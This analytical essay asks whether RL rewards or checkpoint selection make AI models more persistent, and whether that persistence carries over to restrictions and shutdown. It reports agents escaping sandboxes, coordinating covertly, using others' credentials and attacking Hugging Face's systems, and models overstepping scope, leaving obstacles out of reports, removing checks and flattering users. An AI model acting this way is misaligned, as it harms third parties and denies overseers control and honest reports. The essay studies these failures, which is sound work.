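If r is the same for both processes, it changes the size of both gains but not which is larger, so the break-even spread stays at about 16 points. That spread falls to 11 points if the benchmark has no noise, and to just under 10 if the noise is unchanged but the developer chooses from 1,000 candidates.

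The two correlations needn't be equal, though. If r were 0.6 across candidates and 0.1 across episodes, selection among candidates with a 5-point spread would gain 4.2 points, and RL would gain 2.2. The correlations could also have opposite signs. Weak candidates might retry often because they make many mistakes, so retrying would correlate with lower scores across candidates even if it helped within each candidate's episodes.

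Long tasks weaken the advantage of RL in another way. Suppose an episode contains 20 failures and the model decides independently whether to retry each one. The share it retries varies between episodes by only 50/√20, or about 11 points, because the individual decisions average out. If that share still has a correlation of 0.3 with success, 0.1 nats per episode adds 1.5 points instead of 6.7. With 100 failures per episode, it adds 0.7 points, slightly less than selection does. RL would need about 0.16 nats to match selection, which isn't much for an episode with 100 decisions.

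The formula also assumes that RL reweights whole episodes, including the parts unrelated to retrying. A model that changed only its retry decision could go from 50% to 56.6% using less than 0.01 nats. If it used the full 0.1 nats on that decision, it would reach 72%.

### Repeating the reweighting

Choosing again from the same 27 checkpoints adds no new variation, but after an RL update the model makes new attempts. Some include a retry and some don't, and the next update can act on that variation.

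In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) describe each policy-gradient update as a move towards the model's own outputs, reweighted by reward. In the simplest version, which they tested alongside GRPO, the program discards every failed attempt and trains the model on those that passed. For a pass-or-fail reward, they prove that the distribution of passing attempts is closer to the current model, in KL divergence, than any other distribution that always passes.

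How far repetition can move a trait depends on what determines success. Suppose the model's text alone determines whether an attempt passes, and the model can learn to produce exactly the passing texts. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, policy-gradient training then ends at the always-passing policy closest to the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same end point for RL with a KL penalty, which discourages moving away from a reference model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy becomes the starting model restricted to its successful outputs. In the example, 65% of the starting model's successful episodes contain a retry, so the retry rate would stop at 65% however long training continued.

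In the second case, success also depends on something the model can't know while it writes, such as a bug in a file it hasn't opened. The model can learn to retry 65% of the time, but it can't learn to predict the unknown factor, so only 54.5% of its new attempts pass. Training on those successes raises the retry rate to 78%, and further rounds raise it to 86%, 92% and 96%. Each round multiplies the odds of retrying by 65/35, or about 1.86. This is cumulative selection, with the model producing new variation each round. Real software tasks probably lie between the two cases.

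If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds, roughly as Gao and colleagues observed for RL steps, ten reweightings of 0.1 nats each in the same direction would leave the model 10 nats from where it started, rather than 1. If the spread of scores stayed the same, they would raise the average score by 4.5 standard deviations. A single round of selection would need more than 100,000 candidates to match that.

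The spread changes, however, as the trait's rate changes. A yes-or-no trait has a standard deviation of 50 points at a rate of 50%, 30 points at 90% and 10 points at 99%, so a trait that is already common moves more slowly. Some evidence suggests that RL also reduces other kinds of variation. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained without a KL penalty, or with the usual kind, did worse on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests this happens because a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much reward as one that gives many different correct answers.

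Developers can also control how far repeated RL updates move a model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run in which the KL penalty came to dominate and the updates shrank. The developers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent snapshot of the model in training, which let the model keep improving. After each replacement, the penalty measures only the change from the new snapshot, so a small penalty at every stage doesn't guarantee a small change overall.

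### Best-of-n and RL at equal KL

In their 2022 comparison of best-of-n and RL, Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to each method. They worked with GPT-3 models and mostly ran RL without a KL penalty. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed these curves, where the constants α and β differ between the two methods:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

RL: d × (α − β ln d)

The αd term has the same square-root growth as the trait-shift formula. The β term describes the loss from optimizing an imperfect imitation of the true reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

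Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n both improved and overoptimized with less divergence from the initial model than RL. For the same proxy reward, RL initially gained less true reward than best-of-n, but its true reward peaked higher. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping RL training early, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

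Later work has mostly supported the efficiency of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it gave a better trade-off between quality and divergence than RL with a KL penalty. Mroueh proved that, for bounded rewards, best-of-n approaches the ideal KL-limited RL policy as n grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

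Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of feedback affects the gains from optimization. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion weights, then optimized against the small models with best-of-n and with the exponential reweighting that KL-penalized RL approximates. Under both methods, the highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

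The theory explains why more data helps so slowly. The true gain after M comparisons can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)), whatever the KL budget, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The experiment reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so it doesn't show how close real RL comes to the ideal.

Best-of-n in these experiments chooses among responses that one model wrote to one prompt, so it uses the same wide variation between episodes as RL. A developer choosing among checkpoints can use only the variation between the checkpoints' averages, so these results don't show that checkpoint selection is more efficient than RL.

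### Shifts in recent RL runs

Recent research offers some evidence on whether 0.1 nats is realistic. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, used competition mathematics to compare a base model with 32 billion weights to two RL-trained versions of it. At each position in an RL version's answers, the team compared that version's next-token probabilities with the base model's. They barely differed at more than 83% of positions for one RL version and more than 98% for the other.

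The team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that can't exceed 0.69 nats, and counted a position as highly divergent above 0.1. Raising a token's probability from 50% to 90% gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of almost exactly 0.1 and a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats. Three such changes in an answer of several thousand tokens would add up to more than one nat of KL divergence. An RL run can therefore easily exceed 0.1 nats per episode while leaving nearly every token unchanged. OpenAI's figure for summarization was around 10 nats.

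These few changes seem to matter a great deal. As the base model wrote, the team replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL model's choices, and accuracy gradually rose to the RL model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's answers removed the gain. RL had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible, and making a model retry more often would require the same kind of shift. But the experiment used mathematics answers and didn't measure retrying.

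The size of the shift also depends on the KL penalty. In an experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the penalty pulled the model back until its divergence was close to zero, and its score on a mathematics competition then improved little. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists several projects that dropped the penalty and got strong results, and two that kept it and reported large improvements.

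Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL reached the same accuracy on a new task as supervised training while shifting the model much less, as measured by KL divergence. They also found that the size of this shift predicted how far a model's scores fell on unrelated tests. In their language-model experiments, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in those drops. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller shifts and smaller drops with RL, but the correlation between shift and drop was only 0.52. KL divergence measured on the training task is therefore a rough guide to how the model has changed elsewhere.

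### When reward stops favouring the trait

A correlation of 0.3 between retrying and success means retrying accounts for 9% of the variance in success. Most of the rest may come from task-specific skills, such as knowing a programming library or writing a correct test. RL also reinforces those skills, and as first attempts improve, retrying explains less of the difference between good and bad episodes.

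RL also exerts no pressure to increase a trait once more of it stops raising the reward. A second attempt at a failing test may help a lot, a fifth may help a little, and a fiftieth may not help at all. The average reward then favours a few retries followed by a change of approach or an honest report of failure. If the reward is purely pass-or-fail and there is no limit on time or text, useless retries don't lower the reward, so RL might not remove them either.

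When futile effort lowers the score, r can be negative. In the example, a retry raises the chance of passing from 35% to 65%, so it is worth 0.3 of a reward on average. If the developer subtracts more than 0.3 for each retry, training will make retrying rarer. On impossible tasks, even a tiny penalty is enough. A time limit can have the same effect without an explicit penalty, because a model that spends its time on a hopeless step won't finish the others. Checkpoint selection responds to the same incentives. If a benchmark has strict time limits, the selected checkpoint may be the one that gives up soonest on dead ends.

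## How selection and training act on each other

Developers apply RL and selection to the same models, usually in turns. RL produces a series of checkpoints, developers keep one, and they often continue training from that checkpoint.

Suppose RL raises a model's retry rate steadily from 50% to 90%, and the developer saves 27 checkpoints along the way, whose retry rates have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Choosing one of the 27 takes less than 5 bits, and keeping the last instead of the first raises the retry rate by 40 points. But RL produced that whole difference. Without it, all 27 would still retry half the time, and the choice wouldn't affect the retry rate. Selection only preserves the change, and a developer who kept the last checkpoint without testing any of them would get the same result.

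Separating the effects of training and selection is harder when a developer chooses between models trained with different recipes. If a recipe with a strict time limit produces a model that retries 40% of the time, and a recipe without one produces a model that retries 90% of the time, the released model's persistence depends on both how the models were trained and which one the developer chose.

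### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending a run when a score other than the reward is best, or going back to the checkpoint where that score was best. The reward may still be rising at that point. The other score might come from problems kept out of training, or from a test of how often the model gets around restrictions.

Some people argue that early stopping amounts to training on the sum of the two scores, because a checkpoint survives only if it does well on both. The objection is that the second score never enters the gradient. It only settles which saved checkpoint survives, and with a dozen checkpoints that is less than 4 bits. The objection is right about the mechanism, but a few bits can matter a lot when RL has already spread the checkpoints far apart. Here is an invented run:

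| RL step | Retries after a failure | Goes around a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 1% |
| 200 | 70% | 3% |
| 300 | 78% | 8% |

A developer who tolerates at most 3% rule-breaking keeps the checkpoint from step 200. This avoids five percentage points of rule-breaking but also reduces retrying by eight points. If the reward had penalized the model each time it went around a restriction, training might have reached 78% retrying with rule-breaking still at 1%. Early stopping can't achieve that combination because no checkpoint in the run has it.

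Early stopping also needs a second score that doesn't share the reward's faults. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to the true reward in RL, d × (α − β ln d), peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). A developer would have to measure the true reward to stop exactly there. A second score with the same faults as the reward being optimized would keep rising past the peak, so the developer would stop too late.

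OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour at successive steps of an RL run. The company uses the results to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. Pausing the run is early stopping. If researchers modify the rewards instead, the misbehaviour criterion enters the gradient and can affect every later episode. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

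### When a benchmark becomes a training task

The log2(N) limit on checkpoint selection no longer applies once a developer builds training tasks that resemble the benchmark. For a benchmark of 500 software repairs, a developer might write 500 similar tasks and have the model attempt each 160 times during training. Those 80,000 rewards could supply up to 80,000 bits of information about what kind of work passes, even if none of the benchmark's answers leak into training.

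Developers have good reason to train models on prompts like those a leaderboard uses, because models usually improve most at the tasks they train on. Singh and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena data showed that such training can substantially improve a model's results on the leaderboard.

Outsiders can rarely tell when a developer has trained towards a particular benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces a model trained to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law, finance and accounting. It also reports a gain of 6.2 points over the previous Astra on GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of long projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI doesn't say that it modelled training tasks on this benchmark, and it might have trained for the same work only because customers pay for it.

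The effect on persistence depends on which benchmark details the developer copies into the training tasks. If a benchmark has many tools that break halfway through a task, training tasks modelled on it will reward recovery. If it also has restrictions that a model can get around, and the grader checks only the finished work, the training tasks will reward getting around them. With checkpoint selection alone, those details could influence the model only through the choice of checkpoint.

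### The GPT-4o update

Developers also select among changes to training. OpenAI said that updates to GPT-4o often combined many small adjustments that it had first tested separately. Accepting or rejecting each of ten adjustments supplies at most 10 bits of information, but each accepted adjustment can change the rewards in a great many episodes.

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. If so, testing each change separately couldn't have revealed the problem.

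The trial with users was a poor second criterion because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well. The trial also measured which responses users preferred and how much they used the model, but these measures too can favour a model that flatters people.

Training made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI released it despite the expert testers' doubts, which were the most independent warning the company had. OpenAI first reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. It then restored the previous version, again selecting among existing candidates, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training, since a rollback doesn't stop the next training run from producing the same fault. The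 company said it would block future launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly and user trials looked good.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the release gate

A release gate is a check that a model must pass before the developer makes it available. In September 2026, OpenAI used one to block the release of a model that had become more persistent.

GPT-6 Astra had come out at the start of that month. OpenAI reported that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, after improvements ranging from pretraining data to RL grading. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "model laziness". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety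 Concerns* explains that this includes a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard.

Jain said the model nevertheless fell short on staying within scope and telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from being lazy when it "hits friction".

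The gate came after the behaviour, so the gate can't have caused it. Training in the broad sense did, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the model before and after RL, or said how many other candidates it had already rejected. RL is a plausible source of both the greater persistence and the overstepping, but the evidence is one model with no published figures, so the two may have had separate causes.

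GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October, is some evidence against a fixed trade-off. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it solved 50.3% of tasks on a command-line benchmark, compared with 21.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI says the new model is also more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about what blocked it. However, it may just be more skilled, since neither result measures how often it keeps trying.

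Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept whatever its training had added from reaching users, who still had GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't change the shelved model. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the model's base architecture and run more RL for later GPT-6 models. If the weights carry over as well, later training will have to remove the trait that led OpenAI to shelve the model.

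OpenAI released the next Astra model on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That is close to one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1, so this time OpenAI released a model that still had some of that fault.

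Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's guide suggests prompts that tell it to make reversible assumptions and keep working, so developers can make the model more persistent again without changing its weights.

### What a gate can miss

A gate's usefulness depends on how reliably its tests detect faults. Suppose half of all candidates have a fault, and the gate catches 90% of the faulty ones and passes every sound one. About 9% of the models that pass will still have the fault. If the gate catches only half of the faulty candidates, the share rises to 33%. Retraining until a model passes doesn't lower this share if each new attempt is as likely to have the fault and to pass despite it.

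Models that recognize tests could make this worse, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. Unexpectedly, though, OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores still helped to rank them.

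Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's tests of staying within scope, but Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. A gate that relied on either result alone would be misleading.

OpenAI has since put gates earlier in the process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI also has auditor agents, AI models that keep altering a task to provoke misbehaviour. These have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing checks that blocked their progress. The company turns such findings into fixed tests, which can inform later decisions about training and release.

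### The best case for selection

Selection can matter more than RL when the reward doesn't depend on a trait. If a coding reward depends only on whether the program works, the honesty of the model's final message doesn't affect the reward. The correlation between the two is then zero, so under the trait-shift formula RL pushes honesty in neither direction, though honesty may still differ between runs by chance. Suppose the candidates' honesty has a spread of 2 points, and noise adds as much variation to the test scores as the real differences do. A developer who tests honesty directly and keeps the best of 27 candidates then gains about 2.8 points.

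Self-continuation could be a trait of this kind if no training task involves a shutdown. Even then, RL might change it as a side effect of rewarding something else, so the correlation might not be zero.

Selection also has a large effect when candidates differ widely. If 26 candidates retry half the time and one, from an unusual recipe, retries 90% of the time, choosing that one raises the retry rate by 40 percentage points in a single step. The developer may not have known that the recipe would have this effect, and might have dropped it if not for the benchmark.

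Small gains could also build up over many generations of models, but only if new models inherit them. In the earlier example of 27 candidates, each choice added 0.8 points. Ten generations would add 8 points if each new model kept all of the accumulated gain. If only half of the accumulated gain survived each new round of training, the total could never exceed 1.6 points, however many generations followed.

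A new model is most likely to inherit a trait when it starts from the old model's weights. A model pretrained from scratch can still be trained with the old recipe and tasks, or on text the old model wrote. These can also pass on a trait, but are much less certain to.

### Breeding from winners

In population-based training, a program trains many models side by side with different settings, such as different learning rates. Periodically, it replaces the weights and settings of the worst performers with copies from the best, alters the copied settings slightly, and continues training. Each replacement is a selection step, but the candidates aren't fixed, because the scores from one round affect which weights and settings the next round starts from.

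Repeated selection can pass more feedback to the final model than a single choice can. Choosing one of 27 models passes on at most about 4.75 bits. If a program makes 27 new variants of each chosen model and continues for 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 4,755 bits. There are 27^1000 possible results, so nobody could have prepared them all in advance.

Evolution strategies are closer still to ordinary RL. They don't usually keep a single winner. Each copy i gets its own random noise εᵢ, scaled by σ, and the update uses the scores of all n copies:

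new weights = old weights + (η / nσ) × (score₁ε₁ + … + scoreₙεₙ)

Here η is the learning rate. With normally distributed noise, εᵢ/σ is the gradient of the log-probability of drawing copy i. The update therefore averages score times the gradient of a log-probability, as a policy gradient does, but over copies of the weights instead of episodes. If such a search made a model more persistent, we could defensibly call the cause "selection" in the biological sense, but we could infer little from it about a developer who picks one of 27 finished checkpoints.

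### Competition between developers

A broader kind of selection takes place after release, when companies decide which models to buy, copy and build on. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection applies to AI systems as it does to organisms, because it requires only variation, inheritance and differences in success. Companies and militaries under competitive pressure will adopt whatever works best. A system that can break a rule when this is useful has more options than one that can't, so it will tend to win. The systems that spread will then be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, even if they have no selfish intent.

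Hendrycks expects AI systems to develop self-preservation, since a system must keep running to achieve its goals. He argues that even if some developers build safe models, others will build less constrained ones that outcompete them. AI generations could also pass far faster than biological ones, leaving people little time to respond.

Selection can't favour a trait that never arises, however useful the trait would be. A wolf with a sniper rifle would be a superb hunter, but no mutation gives a wolf a rifle. To predict what selection will favour, we need to know what variation training produces and who does the choosing. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and customers may likewise avoid a model that ignores instructions or resists being switched off.

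The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as proof that the logic isn't tied to biology, also shows where the disagreement lies:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is a model's level of the trait, w is the number of its descendants, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a model and its descendants. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of everything that changes the trait between generations, including training.

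Suppose two equally common models go around restrictions in 2% and 6% of tasks, an average of 4%, and successors of the worse-behaved model make up 60% of the next generation. Selection alone would raise the average to 4.4%. If safety training also halves the rate in both models' successors, the average falls to 2.2%, even though competition favours the trait. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on his further claim that competition will weaken safety measures as well as select among models.

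OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a small piece of evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since OpenAI made it on the day its main rival, Anthropic, launched a new model. But the decision was voluntary, and a company under more pressure might decide differently. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

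## Whether reward on long tasks produces a general disposition to persist

RL could make a model retry failed code more often and leave it unchanged everywhere else. The claim that rewards on long tasks create a general disposition to persist, strong enough to carry a model past human limits or make it resist a shutdown, rests on five premises:

1. On long tasks, carrying on after a setback raises the expected reward.
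2. This is true in many training environments, so their updates push the model in the same direction.
3. The tendency carries over to tasks that training didn't include.
4. It also carries over to restrictions that people have set.
5. It also carries over to shutdown, replacement and modification.

The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. But a model can learn to get around a restriction even if some of the premises are false. If a training task directly rewards this behavior, the model can learn it without any general tendency to persist.

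### Whether carrying on pays

As in the earlier retry example, time limits and penalties can cause continued attempts to lower a model's reward. How long it is worth persisting then depends on how likely the task is to be hopeless.

Suppose 80% of tasks are solvable, and each attempt at a solvable task succeeds 30% of the time. After k failures in a row,

chance that the next attempt succeeds = 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.7^k) / (0.8 × 0.7^k + 0.2)

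The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 24% at first, 12% after five failures and 3% after ten. If each attempt deducts 5% of the reward for success, the model should stop after nine failures. If there is no penalty for attempts, it should never stop, because the chance never reaches zero. Whether the first premise is true therefore depends on the reward rule, which developers choose.

Hopeless tasks played a large part in an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent (a copy of a model working with tools) had to exploit a specified weakness to break into a target program. Some agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

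The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet the agents rarely gave up. Many of them exchanged ideas on an unauthorized message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

These agents persisted during a test, which doesn't show that rewards had taught them to. But training had included similar situations. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it can't ensure that every training task is solvable in the intended way, because its runs are very large and the tools sometimes fail. Some agents responded by exploring parts of the system that were out of bounds, found another way to finish and received the reward. An agent that stopped and reported the fault would presumably have received nothing, so going out of bounds may be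 the only kind of persistence that is rewarded on a broken task.

### Whether the updates add up

Even a weak link between persistence and reward could matter if it appears in enough environments. Suppose the update from each environment raises a model's general tendency to persist by 1 unit, and also moves it up or down at random by about 10 units for reasons specific to that environment. After 100 environments, the consistent part adds up to 100 units, and the random part is typically about 10 × √100 = 100 units. After 10,000 environments, the consistent part is 10,000 units and the random part only about 1,000.

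The claim that reward on long tasks produces a general disposition to persist assumes that all the environments reinforce a single tendency. Rerunning a program, rewording a search and asking a colleague again are all ways to persist, but a model might handle them separately, in which case the updates would build three separate habits instead of a general disposition.

The environments may also push in opposite directions. If a third of them have strict time limits and discourage persistence as strongly as the rest encourage it, the net push toward persistence is a third of what it would be if they all encouraged it. A capable model can instead learn to persist where time is plentiful and give up early where it isn't, which would earn more reward than a fixed level of persistence in both.

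OpenAI's technical report gives two examples from quite different training tasks. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site that gave users no way to set the time. Both agents went outside the intended bounds and earned a reward for it.

OpenAI also reviewed old training records and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over the course of a run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The second premise predicts such a rise, and this is the closest thing in OpenAI's account to a comparison of a model before and after RL. But the published curve covers only part of one run and doesn't separate the environments, so the rise could come from many kinds of task or just a few. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may have probed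 more because probing had started to work.

### Narrow and broad learning

Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a reason to expect that a tendency to persist will stay narrow. Ord argues that RL is very good at producing deep ability in one area but poor at spreading it to others. When DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games, practice at one game usually made it harder to learn another. DeepMind also had an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played tic-tac-toe. Ord expects language models to show more of this narrowness as developers rely more on RL, because the gains will come mainly in the areas they train on.

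Policy gradients could produce this unevenness because they can only strengthen what a model already tries. Suppose a model usually responds to a bug by matching it to a familiar type and applying the usual fix, and only rarely investigates what is wrong. The usual fix appears in far more of the successful episodes, so training may strengthen it until the rarer approach disappears, even if the rarer approach would have worked on a wider range of problems. In the same way, training might strengthen the habit of editing the code and rerunning the tests without affecting the model's broader tendency to persist.

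The argument for broad learning is that an effective update can be too small to hold a separate rule for each kind of task. An update of 208 bits was enough for a large gain in mathematics, whereas unrelated yes-or-no rules for 1,000 kinds of task would take about 1,000 bits. If an update that small changes behaviour on all 1,000, it must work through something they have in common.

This is a good argument against a long list of separate rules, but it doesn't show that the change is general. The original model can already distinguish a failed test from a failed library search, so changing a single number could strengthen a habit that applies only to failed tests. Ordinary RL also adjusts far more than 13 numbers and doesn't particularly favor the smallest change that works, so a real training run could still teach the model many separate rules.

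Ord's examples also have a weakness, because they concern skill. Playing Go well takes a lot of knowledge, little of which helps with tic-tac-toe. Carrying on after a failure takes no specialist knowledge, so a model could apply the same tendency to an unfamiliar task even if it did the task badly. The Atari agents also lacked the broad pretraining that gives a language model a shared concept of failure across different kinds of work.

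OpenAI reports a similar spread for another tendency. It trains some models to work in groups, using a tool for passing messages. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool found their own ways to communicate, and OpenAI believes that this began as a generalization from the group training. If so, the tendency would have carried over to conditions other than those that produced it. However, this happened during training, where later rewards could have strengthened the tendency, and OpenAI's explanation does not come from a controlled test.

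A direct test of the third premise wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could start with a model that retries after half of its failures in both coding and library searches, train it by RL on long coding tasks alone, and plant failures in both kinds of work before and after training. If the retry rate rose to 80% in coding but stayed at 50% in library searches, the model would have learned a coding habit, whereas a rise to 80% in both would mean the tendency had carried over completely. With 1,000 planted failures for each kind of work at each stage, the standard error of each change would be about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect even modest carryover to library searches.

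The experiment would also need a second copy of the model, trained by RL for just as long on tasks without setbacks. Otherwise a general effect of RL, such as longer answers, could be mistaken for a disposition to persist.

Even if the tendency to persist is narrow, developers could make it broad in practice by training on many kinds of long task. Much of pretraining's apparent generality may come from similar breadth, since it covers nearly every subject people write about. A model trained on long tasks in law, science, software and office work would encounter few unfamiliar settings where it might behave differently.

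### From setbacks to restrictions

The fourth premise is that a model that has learned to get past failed tests will treat security rules the same way, because both can keep it from finishing a task. This isn't inevitable. A model could learn to try hard within the rules, just as most people who persist at their jobs don't break the law to get them done.

The long-running model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox seems at first to support the premise. It had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In one internal evaluation, according to OpenAI, it had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to report the results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were for participants to publish them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions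 and spent an hour finding a way past the restriction on outside access, whereas earlier models gave up on publishing.

That was persistence past a limit, but several things could explain it. The two sets of instructions conflicted, and the model followed the wrong one. The earlier models hadn't found a way out, so they may have stopped because they were less able. OpenAI later gave the model memory training, which also kept it within its limits for longer. This suggests that part of the problem was the model losing track of a restriction, rather than treating it as one more setback.

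A longer run also gives a model more chances to break a rule. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going around a restriction in each hour of work. It will do so at least once in 1% of one-hour sessions, 21% of day-long sessions and 52% of three-day sessions, even though its hourly tendency never changes. OpenAI reports that agents with harder tasks and more reasoning were more likely to take part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI would need to compare rates per hour or per opportunity to show that persistence had changed how the agents treated restrictions, and not just how long they were exposed to them.

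Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task, so forgetting doesn't explain the incident well. The evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the investigation, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

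The agents' instructions said to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. METR found no agent that concluded attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part, and another avoided damaging Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

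This is much closer to what the fourth premise predicts, since the agents met a setback, recognized a limit and carried on. But that reasoning also mentions the other agents, and their influence was strong. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. The incident therefore shows what happened once agents with mostly impossible tasks had found each other, and it may be weak evidence of how a single agent would behave alone.

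### What changed along with persistence

Neither case can isolate the effect of rewards on long tasks, because capability, instructions, scaffolding and training all changed together. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI trained the main model in the Hugging Face incident to collaborate with other agents, and quotes the company's description of it as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". The model's persistence may therefore have come from training aimed at persistence, rather than being an accidental result of rewards for finishing tasks.

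METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to this model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale. These shares would reflect a nineteenfold difference in disposition only if OpenAI had launched equal numbers of each and given them similar tasks and budgets. If 95% of the agents launched had been copies of the internal model, the two models would have taken part at the same rate.

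OpenAI later measured how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same models ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt. The test changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so it can't show which mattered more. Such a large drop suggests a tendency that some conditions bring out and others suppress, rather than a fixed disposition that appears in every setting. The tendency could therefore return if a user changed the conditions.

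Another serious possibility is that training rewards rule-breaking directly. The agent that recreated the software library got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. That update directly favoured breaking restrictions, so the model didn't need to learn persistence on tasks first and then extend it to restrictions. Outcome RL would be a source of the behaviour either way, but the remedy would differ. Developers could address directly rewarded rule-breaking by repairing the faulty tasks and graders. If the behaviour came from a general tendency to persist, even perfectly secure training tasks could produce it.

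### Whether persistence extends to shutdown

Hendrycks relies on the usual argument for self-continuation, that a system must keep running to achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals at once. It may want both to finish the task and to respect people's decisions. Continuing to run helps with the first goal but may conflict with the second, so the argument needs a further premise about which goal matters more to the agent.

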